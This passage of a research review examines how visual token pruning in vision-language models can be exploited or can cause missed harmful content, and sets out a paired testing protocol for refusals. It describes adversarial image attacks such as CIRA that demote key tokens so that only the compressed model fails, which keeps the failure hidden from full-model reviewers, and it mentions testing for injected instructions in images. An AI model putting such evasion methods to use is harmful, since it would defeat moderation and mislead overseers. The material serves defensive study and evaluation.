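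The team used this definition to test whether the choice of tokens causes the errors. They collected failures in LLaVA with VisionZip, which keeps some tokens individually and merges the rest. For each failure, they swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for the same number of discarded ones, then ran the model again on the same altered image. When 128 tokens reach the language model, only eight are swapped.

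| Tokens swapped | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Random kept tokens for random discarded ones | 17.4% |
| Unhelpful kept tokens for random discarded ones | 28.0% |
| Random kept tokens for helpful discarded ones | 33.4% |
| Unhelpful kept tokens for helpful discarded ones | 42.0% |

Guided and random swaps used the same altered image and the same number of tokens, so the choice of tokens must have caused the difference in their results. An operator could not use guided swaps as a repair, because identifying the helpful tokens required the correct answer. More than half of the failures remained after the guided swap, perhaps because eight or so tokens were too few or because the attack had damaged the tokens themselves. Random swaps corrected about one failure in six, which suggests that some of the failures were borderline.

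Restoring discarded tokens helped more when the attack had changed their content less. The benefit was 20.5 percentage points in the least-changed third of cases and 10.3 in the most-changed third. An attacker who wants the model to fail only under compression therefore has reason to lower the ranking of important tokens without changing their content, which also helps preserve the model's answer when it keeps all tokens.

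Li and colleagues built such an attack, called CIRA. The attacker needs access to the image encoder, which is often public, but not to the language model, the question or the compression method. The attacker also needs only a rough range for the number of tokens kept. The team made one altered version of each image and reused it with four compression methods, each set to keep 192, 128, 64 or 32 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. For comparison, they also ran CAGE, CAA and *VEAttack* (2026), an earlier attack on the image encoder that ignores compression.

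| Attack | Compression-specific failures | Failures with full tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 5.49% | 45.95% |
| CAGE | 5.92% | 50.20% |
| CAA | 3.24% | 3.32% |
| CIRA | 20.35% | 6.92% |

VEAttack and CAGE break about half of the full-token answers, and an answer that is already wrong with full tokens cannot count as a compression-specific failure. Their low rates therefore don't show that compressed models resist these attacks.

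CIRA's rate rose from 12.04% with 192 tokens to 28.78% with 32. It was highest for PruMerge, at 32%, and between 15% and 18% for VisionZip, FastV and VisPruner, which keeps a mix of important and varied tokens. The FastV result is notable because the method ranks tokens by attention in the language model, which the attacker never used.

The attack also worked on newer models, but less evenly. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average failure rate was between 5% and 11% on POPE, depending on the compression method, and between 31% and 50% on the reading test TextVQA. However, few operators would choose the TextVQA settings, because compression alone cut the model's accuracy on that test from 88.6% to between 32% and 43%, averaged over the numbers of tokens tested.

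### Why CAA scored only a few percent

CAA had an average gap of 47.61% in its own paper but caused compression-specific failures in only 3.24% of cases in Li and colleagues' test. The two measures differ, but the lower figure is probably due mainly to smaller pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, while Li and colleagues allowed only 4.

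The compression method explains less. Three of the four methods in Li's test choose tokens before the ranking inside the language model that CAA targets, but CAA averaged only 3% even under FastV, which prunes where CAA attacks. The number of tokens doesn't explain the result either. Zhang's main setting kept about 115 of LLaVA's tokens, and CAA scored 2.90% on POPE in Li's test when FastV kept a similar number, 128.

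Li and colleagues attribute CIRA's lead to its broader reordering of tokens. That may be part of the explanation, but under the same small pixel limit, CAA averaged between 31% and 42% on Qwen3-VL with TextVQA, about the same as CIRA. The 3.24% is therefore a result for LLaVA under a strict limit and doesn't contradict the original finding.

### The feature-aware attack

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea with even smaller changes, of at most 2 steps in 255. The attack lowers the priority of important tokens while keeping their content close to the original. With full tokens, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its accuracy on the altered images. Compression then caused it to fail on 22.1% of the questions it had answered correctly both on the altered image with full tokens and on the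 clean image with and without compression. In the same test, the figures for CAA were 89.8% and 15.7%.

Much of the 22.1% probably has little to do with the attack on the token ranking. When the team removed that attack and only preserved the tokens' content, 14.5% of answers still failed after compression, so attacking the ranking added about 8 points. CAA did barely better than the version that left the ranking alone. In a comparable test by Li and colleagues with VisionZip, removing the ranking attack cut CIRA's rate from 18.22% to 3.68%. Yan's rate without the ranking attack may be higher because the team kept only questions that LLaVA got right with the picture and wrong with a black image.

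The LLaVA test also differs from normal use because, after compression, the team refilled all 576 positions with copies of the surviving tokens, so compression did not reduce the language model's computation. On Qwen3.5-9B, the failure rate was 46.4%, but that version of the attack used the whole model and the correct answers, and compression had already lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.6% to 65.1%.

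### Defences

The altered images are hard to detect because the full model handles them normally. Zhang and colleagues compared each image with slightly blurred, rotated or recompressed copies, a method that exposes some older attacks, but clean images and CAA images gave nearly the same results. A detector based on changes in the model's answers did no better than guessing.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on their own attack, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless images. A detector that compares the model's scores before and after small changes to the image caught 2.4% of the attacks, and one that checks for unusual image features caught 13.4%. A monitor of activations throughout the model caught 49.7%, but the team had fitted it on examples from a simpler version of the same attack, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar one.

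Removing suspicious regions lowers accuracy too much. When Zhang and colleagues masked the regions that LLaVA ranked highest, the gap fell from 57.6% to 16.2%, but accuracy on clean images after compression fell from 84.1% to 65.5%. Masking random regions preserved most of the accuracy but left a gap of 46.9%.

Li and colleagues had more success by making the ranking more stable. Their defence makes three copies of the image, each shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both, and ranks the tokens in all four versions. It then keeps the tokens with the best average rank. Important tokens tend to rank highly in several versions, whereas most of the tokens that CIRA promotes rank highly in only one.

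With VisionZip on LLaVA, the defence cut CIRA's failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39% and changed average accuracy on clean images by at most about half a point. The image encoder must process four images instead of one, which uses up some of the time that compression saves. The defence was also much weaker against an attacker who knew about it. An adapted version of CIRA caused failures in 12.70% of cases, compared with 17.04% when the defence was off. Against CAGE, the defence lowered compression-specific failures by about a third, but it cannot prevent the many errors that CAGE causes with full tokens.

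### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

All four studies measure question answering, and none measures refusal. Their benchmarks test whether a model can tell if an object is present, read a sign or choose the correct option. Li and colleagues state that a wrong answer after compression is not necessarily a safety failure, and that a correct full-token answer doesn't establish that safety has survived.

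The results are most relevant to recognising harmful content. Ordinary pruning may already make a moderation model miss a knife, and these attacks suggest that someone could cause that error on purpose. A reviewer who then checked the image with the full model would get the right answer and might see no reason to distrust the system. The attacks require control over every pixel in an image, which anyone uploading a picture to a website has. However, none of the teams tested harmful images, and a model may rank a weapon differently from a chair or a dog.

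As with ordinary pruning, refusal could become more or less likely, depending on whether the displaced tokens show the danger or contain the request. An attacker who wants harmful help has to hide the danger while keeping the request readable, which is harder than causing any wrong answer.

The closest evidence comes from Gu's team, which applied CAGE to pictures of harmful instructions. With FastV, Qwen2.5-VL refused almost none of the altered pictures, but it had refused none of the unaltered ones either, so the test doesn't show that the alteration made the compressed model less safe. An attacker attempting prompt injection might try to make compression keep the tokens of a hidden instruction, but these studies did not test that.

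Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical driving scene. The full model detects the critical cues in an altered image and answers safely, while the compressed model loses them and gives an unsafe "Yes", which leads to a crash. The experiments used no driving benchmark and no vehicle. The studies also changed image files directly, whereas an attacker on the road would have to tamper with the video feed or alter the scene so that the effect survived the camera, distance and changing light.

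The same paper warns about systems that prune more when they are busy. It says that services often automatically adjust the retention rate to the load, but the three works it cites for this are research papers, not accounts of deployed products. If a service works this way, the same picture could get a correct answer at night and a wrong one at the busiest hour. An engineer who repeated the failed request on an idle machine would probably get the correct answer, so the error would look like a random fault unless the service had logged how many tokens it kept.

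## Harmful scenes missing from video summaries

The attacks on compressed models alter pixels, but video models can also miss harmful material that nobody has disguised. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) put violent, criminal or pornographic footage into ordinary videos, where any viewer would notice it. Five video models mostly failed to report it. The team blames this on the models sampling few frames, pooling the tokens within each frame, and making weak use of visual evidence when they generate text. The first two reduce the number of visual tokens, so the study is directly relevant to whether compression makes models miss harmful content.

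### A direct question about harm

The team used 200 ordinary videos and ten harmful clips in each category, and combined them in three ways:

- **Replacement:** a harmful clip replaces four seconds of the video at a random point.
- **Inset:** the clip plays in the bottom-right corner throughout, with sides 20% as long as the frame's.
- **Overlay:** the clip covers every frame at 50% opacity.

The paper describes the problem as summaries that leave out harmful scenes, but its main test used a direct question, such as "Does this video contain violence?" The paper's harmful omission rate is the share of videos for which the model answered no.

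| | Replacement | Inset | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| All models, violence | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| All models, crime | 91% | 87% | 82% |
| All models, pornography | 100% | 76% | 93% |

A model that denies a video contains harm when asked would probably not mention the harm unprompted, so summaries may miss harmful scenes more often than answers to direct questions do. The same group's second paper, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), reports that models often missed more harmful content when asked to summarise, although an attacker had altered the clips in that test.

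Some of the "yes" answers were also unreliable. When asked for details, one model placed a four-second assault 102 minutes into a video that lasted less than three minutes. Others described harmless parts of the original video as the crime.

The rates have two weaknesses. With only ten clips per category, one ambiguous clip affects about a tenth of the videos. The paper also doesn't report how often each model recognises the harmful clips when they play alone. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video answered no at least 93% of the time in every condition, but part of that could be a general tendency to say no.

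Video models can detect harmful content much better when the whole video is harmful. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three public benchmarks, and the models recognised harmful content with over 81% accuracy. The brief or faint appearance of the harmful material therefore probably explains much of the low detection in Cao's study.

### Gaps between sampled frames

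A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, it leaves gaps of 240 frames, or 8 seconds. A four-second clip can fit entirely inside a gap. For a clip of *t* seconds at a random position and a longer gap of *g* seconds, the chance that no sampled frame shows the clip is about

$$P(\text{missed}) \approx 1 - \frac{t}{g}$$

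In this example, the chance that no frame shows the clip is 50%. In a four-minute video with the same 16 frames, the gaps between frames double to 16 seconds and the chance rises to 75%. With 32 frames from the two-minute video, the gaps shrink to 3.9 seconds, so at least one frame always shows the clip.

Missed frames alone would therefore produce an omission rate of about 50% in the two-minute example, but the models' rates were 93% to 100%. Frame counts and video lengths varied, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that models often received a harmful frame and answered "no" anyway.

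The second paper supports this. Of the 32 evenly spaced frames given to the model, an average of 0.92 came from the harmful clip. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B failed to recognise 87.5% of the inserted events, even when the only change to the clip was random noise. One harmful frame among 32 apparently has little effect on the answer.

### Pooling a corner inset

Frame sampling can miss a replacement clip, but an inset appears in every frame. The team attributes the omission of insets to pooling, which lets more frames fit into the model's input. In the paper's example, pooling reduces a 14 × 14 grid of tokens to 7 × 7, leaving 49 of the 196 tokens.

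An inset with sides 20% as long as the frame's covers 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of its area. That corresponds to about eight tokens before pooling and two afterwards. The corner position makes the loss of detail worse, because the edges of the inset don't line up with the grid:

| | 14 × 14 grid | 7 × 7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens entirely inside the inset | 4 | 1 |
| Tokens partly inside it | 5 | 3 |
| Inset's share of the frame | 4% | 4% |

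Pooling doesn't change the inset's share of the frame, but only one of the four tokens that overlap the inset covers the harmful clip alone. The other three mix it with the harmless video around it.

Cao's team varied the size of the inset on LLaVA-Video-7B. The harmful omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories only when the inset reached half the frame's width and height, or a quarter of its area. Size clearly matters, but this doesn't show that pooling is the reason, because a small inset also has few pixels before pooling. If the encoder shrinks each frame to 384 × 384 pixels, for example, an inset at 20% of the frame's width is only about 77 pixels wide.

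### Evidence lost after the encoder

The models missed the overlay in 76% to 100% of videos, even though it covers the whole of every frame and so can't be hidden by a sampling gap or a small size. Raising its opacity from 30% to 70% made little difference. The team thinks the language model relies too heavily on text and on what usually follows it, and makes too little use of the encoder's output.

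To test this, the team compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its vision encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the encoder by itself recognised clearly more of the harmful ones. The encoder's output therefore contained the information needed to recognise them, but the full model failed to use it.

This result doesn't show whether the cause is weak use of visual evidence or token reduction, because pooling takes place between the encoder and the language model. The encoder may also have had an easier task, since researchers usually test an encoder with a probe, a small classifier trained to make one distinction, whereas the full model has to answer a question in words. The overlay is also an unusual image, like a double exposure, and may cause errors unrelated to either explanation.

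### Turning compression off

Cao's team never reran a model with more frames or tokens, so its study does not show how much token reduction contributes. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, using insets and overlays that five video models had already missed and again asking directly about harm. They first applied DiffPure or PAD, two methods for cleaning manipulated images, and then ran each model with and without its token compression. Turning off compression in the LLaVA models removed 2 × 2 pooling and quadrupled the tokens per frame.

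Without compression, the detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Model | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-32B | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |

Compression therefore seems to cause some of the omissions, especially in two of the models. But even without compression, the models missed 89% of these videos, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that compression "is what discards the harmful evidence".

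The true effect could be larger or smaller. DiffPure weakened the harmful content, lowering the match between the frames and descriptions of the harm by 18%, so a test without DiffPure might show a bigger gain. But the team selected only videos that the models had missed, and almost any change to the input might turn some borderline answers from no to yes. The experiment had no control for this, such as a different token layout with no extra detail.

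### Choosing better frames

Better frame selection had a much larger effect on the replacement clips. Cao's second paper tested three systems that score frames by their relevance to a text query before choosing 32 of them. The best, FRAG, scores 256 frames with a full video model and keeps the 32 most relevant. Averaged over six video models and six kinds of harm, models missed these shares of four-second clips:

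| Frame selection | Clips missed |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | About 90% |
| DKS (relevance, avoiding similar frames) | 42% |
| AKS (relevance, spread over the video) | 30% |
| FRAG (relevance only) | 17% |

The figure for evenly spaced frames comes from the first paper, which used partly different models, but the gap is too large for the difference in models to fully explain. FRAG and AKS kept 3.5 to 3.8 of the four available harmful frames, while even spacing kept about one. Models can evidently recognise a brief event when enough of the frames show it, even if the total number of frames stays the same.

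The test gave the selectors unusually good guidance because their query described the harmful clip. A moderator's general question about violence would give weaker guidance, and "Summarise this video" gives none. Relevance scores can also be manipulated. When the team altered the clips to lower their scores, models again missed more than 80% of the clips.

Taking more frames increases the number that show the clip, but not necessarily their share. In one test, AKS chose from about 136 frames, four of which were harmful. It kept none of the four with a budget of 16 frames, 1.69 on average with 32, 2.86 with 64 and all four with 128. The paper argues that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames, not their number, but does not report detection rates for these budgets. If the argument is right, sampling more frames at even intervals would help little once at least one showed the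 clip, because a four-second clip would still take up about 3% of the frames from a two-minute video.

### Pruning in a moderation model

A model trained to moderate video can work well with few tokens. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, built one from InternVL2-8B, which normally uses 256 tokens per frame. SafeWatch works in three stages:

1. A small network divides the video into events, and the model takes one frame from each.
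2. For each written safety policy, the model scores the video tokens by the attention they receive from that policy.
3. The model keeps the highest-scoring tokens and uses them to decide which policies the video violates.

SafeWatch's performance fell by less than 1% when up to 90% of the video tokens were removed. Random pruning did much more damage to a comparison model trained on the same data. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because only SafeWatch had also been trained on pruned input. Without that training, SafeWatch produced unstable output such as repeated phrases.

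SafeWatch's pruning has an advantage over pruning for a general summary because the policies specify the kinds of harm to look for. SafeWatch also reports its result as an average over the benchmark, without separate figures for small or brief harmful content, which pruning would be most likely to remove.

General video benchmarks give even less information about this risk. *Unified Spatiotemporal Token Compression for Video-LLMs at Ultra-Low Retention* (2026) reports that a pruned model kept about 98.4% of its performance with 10% of its tokens, but a short violent scene could disappear without much effect on such a score. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) describes a method that adds some information from discarded tokens to the tokens that mark time. When the model kept 12.5% of its visual tokens, this improved its scores for locating events by 6.5 points under a strict test of timing and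 3.0 under a looser one. The method might also help with brief harmful events, but its tests cover ordinary ones.

### Small objects in still images

No published study appears to test image moderation models on small harmful objects while varying the number of tokens, but some moderation systems are designed to catch such objects. *VModA* (2025) enlarges parts of an image because a model can overlook harmful content that is small or away from the main subject. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) divides each image into regions and scores them separately. This method found 85.8% of the harmful elements in 790 images, with recall 27.4% higher than when a vision-language model located them directly. The method differs from this direct approach in several ways, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of token count.

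Current commercial models show the same weakness in tests with ordinary small objects. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked models 601 questions about details in large photographs. Some services shrink such photographs before the model receives them, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 × 6000 drone photograph reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine enlarged tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for two Claude and two Gemini models.

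Tiles also helped with photographs that Claude received at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5, so shrinking was not the only problem. An object seems easier to recognise when it fills more of the picture, even if all the original pixels were available. This is another reason to doubt that pooling fully explains the missed insets.

When shown only the whole photograph, the Gemini models gave confident wrong answers to 43% to 48% of the questions that they answered correctly only with tiles, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. A moderation service could therefore send Claude's uncertain answers for a closer look, but would miss many of Gemini's errors that way.

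Lower resolution can occasionally help models detect harmful content. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) tested eight models on offensive words drawn as large shapes made of smaller characters. Detection generally improved as the image shrank, most consistently when the small characters were digits, letters or harmless words. At full size, the models tended to read the small text and miss the large word. Moderators who check images at only one resolution could therefore miss harmful content in either the small text or the large shapes.

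### Harm that more frames do not reveal

Checking more frames does not catch every harmful video. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examined safety filters for generated video and distinguished two kinds of missed harm. Some clips contained harmful frames that sparse sampling had skipped, and checking 97 frames caught these. Others were harmful only because of the sequence of actions. A filter blocked 5.4% of the individual frames in these clips, about the same as the 4.6% it blocked in harmless control clips, so checking more frames one at a time would not help.

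Harm can also depend on how harmless scenes combine, as when a video cuts between a group of people and an animal to make a racist comparison. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested more than 30 models on such videos, and each detected fewer than 45% of the harmful ones. For three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose sharply as the number of frames increased from 2 to 8, then changed by at most 1.7 points up to 64 frames. Raising the resolution above 480p made no measurable difference. Training on similar videos raised detection by more than 60 points in the strongest models, which suggests that they already had the visual information but had not learned to connect the scenes.

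Real uploads mix all these kinds of harm. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini was given either the video itself or sampled frames. It identified 58% of the videos that human annotators had labelled harmful when using the video, and 52% when using frames. A Qwen model identified 24% with either input. Only 59% of Gemini's harmful labels were correct with video, compared with 68% with frames, so its higher detection rate with video may come partly from labelling more videos harmful overall.

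## How to test the safety of a compressed model

A model's safety can depend on how many visual tokens it receives and which ones, so the results of a safety test apply only to the settings tested. An operator therefore needs to know which settings the service runs, including any that change without the operator choosing it.

### What operators can change

The large providers' documentation in late 2026 describes shrinking images, not pruning their tokens. OpenAI offers a "detail" setting with the values low, high, original and auto, and measures image size in patches 32 pixels wide. With GPT-6 Astra, a photograph of 4,096 × 3,072 pixels takes 12,288 patches at its original size, at most 2,500 at high detail and 192 at low detail. The setting defaults to auto, which for this model means the original size.

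The same detail setting can have a different effect on another model. Low detail on GPT-5.4 allows images up to 2,048 pixels on a side, so the same photograph takes 3,072 patches, more than it would at high detail. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra without changing the low setting would cut its patches by a factor of 16.

| Model or software | Setting | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
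| GPT-6 Astra | Detail | Up to 256 patches (low) to 30,000 (original) | Original |
| Gemini 3 and 4, images | Media resolution | 280 to 2,240 tokens | 1,120 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, video | Media resolution | 70 or 280 tokens per frame | 70 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | Size of the uploaded image | Up to 4,784 tokens | Larger images shrunk |
| Gemma 4 | Token budget per image | 70 to 1,120 tokens | 280, with a proposal for 1,120 |
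| vLLM, video | Pruning rate | 0 to just under 1 | No pruning |

The Gemini figures come from Google's *Media resolution*, the Claude figures from Anthropic's *Vision*, and the list of Gemma budgets from Google's *Vision understanding*. The proposal to raise Gemma's default is on the 31-billion-parameter model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It changes a few numbers in two configuration files but not the weights. Two companies could therefore run the same weights under the same name while one uses four times as many tokens per image.

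vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, comes closest to the pruning in the experiments. Its vLLM configuration page has a pruning rate for video but none for still images. The rate controls a method from *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025), which removes patches that barely change from one frame to the next. The paper reports up to a fourfold reduction in the wait for the first word, without loss of accuracy, when the method removes 75% of the tokens.

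Pruning is off by default, but some published examples turn it on. The sample command in vLLM's *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* sets the pruning rate to 0.5, and Hugging Face's *Optimize multimodal deployments with vLLM* sets it to 0.7 for a version of the same model. An engineer who copies either command serves a pruned model, perhaps without thinking about it.

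### Settings that change by themselves

Claude shrinks any image above the model's size limits unless the operator asks for an error instead. For example, a 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot becomes 2,576 × 1,449 pixels on Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,456 × 819 on older ones. But the service rejects oversized screenshots that an application returns to Claude's computer-use tools, so the application has to shrink them itself, and its resizing code also needs testing.

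Gemini's video processing can vary more. By default it takes one frame per second, but in the "agentic" mode of several Flash models, the model selects which parts of a video to load and adjusts the frame rate and resolution to the prompt. Google recommends this mode as a starting point and reports that it uses up to 88% fewer tokens. Two questions about the same video can lead the model to inspect different frames. For example, a question about violence might lead it to load frames of a brief assault that a request for a summary could miss. The response lists the steps in which the model loaded video, so an operator can at least record when this happened.

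vLLM also lets a single request override the server's image-processing defaults. An operator who tests only those defaults may miss settings that users can reach.

### What documentation and official guidance cover

The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic guides discuss how image settings affect detail, cost and speed, but not whether they affect refusals. Google advises developers to test different resolutions for the best balance of quality, latency and cost, but does not mention safety. The Hugging Face guide warns that stronger video pruning "may affect output quality". Neither that guide nor vLLM's configuration page warns about pruning's effect on safety.

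NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) partly describes the safety training of a model that supports video pruning. The first stage that trained on all input types together used about 9,000 image and 14,000 text safety examples, out of 30.5 million examples in total. The data list for that stage has no separate entry for video safety. The next stage included 45,000 safety examples of unspecified type. Since the pruning setting affects only video, an operator of this model has good reason to test refusals directly on pruned video.

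Official guidance supports testing a model as people will use it, but only in general terms. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's July 2025 text, developers of the most capable models should match the expected context of use when they evaluate a model, including its tools and supporting software. The text doesn't mention image resolution or visual tokens. It also concentrates on large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it largely doesn't cover a moderation model that misses a knife. A company that only turns on pruning in someone else's model would probably fall outside the code too, because the code is for model developers and the company trains nothing.

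The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations measure a system's performance under conditions similar to those of deployment and monitor the system in production. By that standard, a company that serves a pruned model should test the pruned model itself. But the framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of test to the organisation.

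An operator can't rely on a developer's published refusal rate unless the developer measured it at the same image setting, because a rate for full-size images may be wrong for the same model at 280 visual tokens.

### Running each input twice

A paired test gives the model the same input twice, once with all visual tokens and once at a deployed compression setting, and compares the answers. It can use the divergence ratios described earlier, with refusal in place of correctness. The text, system prompt, sampling temperature, software version and judge have to stay the same, or a change in the set-up can look like an effect of compression, as probably happened in the TextVQA results of Sun and colleagues.

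With a closed model, "full tokens" can only mean the highest setting the provider offers, because the provider may compress images internally in ways the operator can't switch off.

Li and colleagues provide a useful template because they use the same images at every token budget. However, they leave out any question that the model gets wrong on the clean image, either with or without compression. This isolates the effect of an attack, but it means that the rates for 32 and 192 tokens cover different sets of questions. It also excludes errors that compression causes without an attack. An operator choosing between settings should therefore count every input.

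The jailbreak set should include some requests whose danger is only in the picture, some where it is only in the text, and some where it is split between the two, because pruning may affect these differently. It also needs some requests that the full model refuses only part of the time. If the model refuses every request by a wide margin, the test can't detect a moderate weakening. Even if pruning causes no lost refusals in 500 prompts, the true rate of loss on similar prompts could be as high as about 0.6%.

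Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart that looks similar, such as a question about using a kitchen knife as a weapon and one about cleaning it. Without the harmless requests, a setting that makes the model refuse everything would appear safest. Gu's team left out this check when testing its pruning rule.

To test recognition, the tester can paste the same harmful object into ordinary scenes at several sizes, in the centre and near the edges, and use a harmless object of similar size for comparison. Token counts can help the tester choose the sizes. If the tokens cover an image evenly, an object that fills 1% of it gets about 11 tokens at Gemini's default setting, fewer than three at the low setting, and less than one at Gemma 4's smallest budget. The tester should ask both a direct question ("Is there a weapon in this picture?") and an open one ("What is happening here?"),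 since a model may answer the first correctly but not mention the weapon when answering the second.

Tests with video should also vary how long the harmful material appears and, for vLLM's pruning, whether it moves. At one frame per second, a four-second clip can't fall between sampled frames, but it supplies only about four of them. According to vLLM's code documentation, the program keeps all tokens from the first frame at any pruning rate. The cuts therefore fall on later frames, where a poster that stays on the wall throughout may lose most of its tokens. Moving content can lose tokens too, because the program removes a fixed share of each video's tokens. At a rate of 0.7, a video in which half the patches keep changing must lose some of the changing ones.

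The tester should place injected instructions inside a real task, such as summarising an invoice that also contains an order to forward it to a stranger. The tester should record whether the model identifies the order, follows it, and still completes the user's task. For an agent that can click or send messages, the tester has to run the test in a closed environment and score the agent's actions, since it may mention a suspicious instruction and still follow it. Some images should also contain text that becomes legible only when the image is shrunk, like those that Zhao and colleagues made.

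### Controls

**Repeated full-token runs** measure how often answers change without pruning. Models usually choose words partly at random, and even at a temperature of zero, results can vary slightly because the server groups requests differently each time. If 3% of answers flip between two full-token runs, a 4% flip rate after pruning is little evidence that pruning caused a problem.

**Random pruning** removes as many tokens as the deployed method but chooses them at random. If it changes refusals as much as the deployed method does, the loss of tokens is probably responsible. If the deployed method does more damage, its choice of tokens matters, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The tester should repeat the random selection several times, because a single draw may happen to keep or remove the important part of a picture. This control isn't possible with a closed model,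 since the operator has no access to the tokens.

**Plain downsampling at equal cost** tests whether the pruning method is worth having at all. Liao and colleagues match the two with

$$\frac{1}{D^2} = 1 - C$$

where *C* is the share of tokens that compression removes and *D* is the factor by which the image's width and height shrink. Removing 96% of the tokens, for example, corresponds to dividing each side by five. In their tests on Qwen2-VL at a 93.75% reduction, shrinking the image preserved 71.0% of average performance, while the four compression methods preserved between 59.5% and 63.2%. If shrinking also preserves refusals better, an operator has little reason to prune, except perhaps for charts, where some pruning methods did better.

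Using smaller images as a control for token pruning requires a model that accepts images of different sizes. LLaVA-1.5 enlarges a small picture back to its fixed input size, so shrinking removes detail without reducing computation. Even at equal token counts, a smaller image takes less computation to encode than a full-size image whose tokens are pruned, so the fairest comparison matches measured running time.

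### Filters and the two versions of an image

A service with an external filter should test the filter on both the original and the reduced image, because each can contain something the other doesn't. A small knife that is visible in the original may be lost in the reduced copy. Reducing the image may also make a hidden instruction legible in the copy that the model receives, and a filter that screens only originals would miss it.

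To run this test, the operator has to reproduce the provider's resizing. Anthropic's published rule for Claude is to use the largest size that keeps the image's proportions, stays within the limit on the longer side and fits the token budget. Matching the dimensions may not be enough for hidden text, since its legibility can also depend on how the resizing software blends neighbouring pixels.

A filter can check the original image, but token pruning produces no picture of what remains for the language model. The operator therefore has to test the filter and the pruned model together and count how many harmful inputs get past both. The operator should also report the model's results without the filter, because a strong filter can hide that the model refuses far less often until someone finds a way around the filter.

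### A worked example

Suppose an operator gives a model 500 harmful prompts, first with full tokens and then with pruning. The numbers are invented.

| | Refused when pruned | Not refused when pruned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with full tokens | 230 | 25 | 255 |
| Not refused with full tokens | 10 | 235 | 245 |
| Total | 240 | 260 | 500 |

The refusal rate falls from 51% to 48%. If real requests resembled the test set, the model would refuse about 3 fewer of every 100 harmful requests. The drop doesn't show how many of the new answers would help an attacker, because some may be confused or irrelevant.

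Pruning changes the model's behaviour on 35 prompts, or 7%. This figure is more useful to anyone who has checked particular cases and expects them to stay the same. The pruned model also no longer refuses 25 of the 255 prompts that the original refused, or about 10%. This second figure matters most for deliberate misuse, because the ten newly refused prompts don't make up for the 25 that now work.

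McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 465 prompts on which the two runs agree:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(25-10)^2}{25+10} = \frac{225}{35} \approx 6.4$$

Here *b* is the number of refusals lost and *c* the number gained. If losses and gains were equally likely, a value of 6.4 or more would occur about 1% of the time, or 1.7% by an exact calculation. The fall in refusals is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

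Pairing the results by prompt makes this small test informative. If the operator had used 500 prompts for the full model and a different 500 for the pruned one, a gap at least as large as the one between 51% and 48% would occur by chance about 34% of the time, even if pruning had no effect.

The statistic doesn't measure how serious the change is. With 5,000 prompts and the same proportions, it would be 64, but the refusal rate would still fall by 3 points. The statistic can also be close to zero when many answers change. If pruning lost 18 refusals and gained 17, the flip rate would still be 7%, but the statistic would be 0.03.

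The controls might give these results, also invented:

| Second run, compared with the first full-token run | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Change in refusal rate | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens again | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Deployed pruning | 25 | 10 | −3.0 points | 7.0% |
| Random pruning | 14 | 12 | −0.4 points | 5.2% |
| Downsampling | 15 | 11 | −0.8 points | 5.2% |

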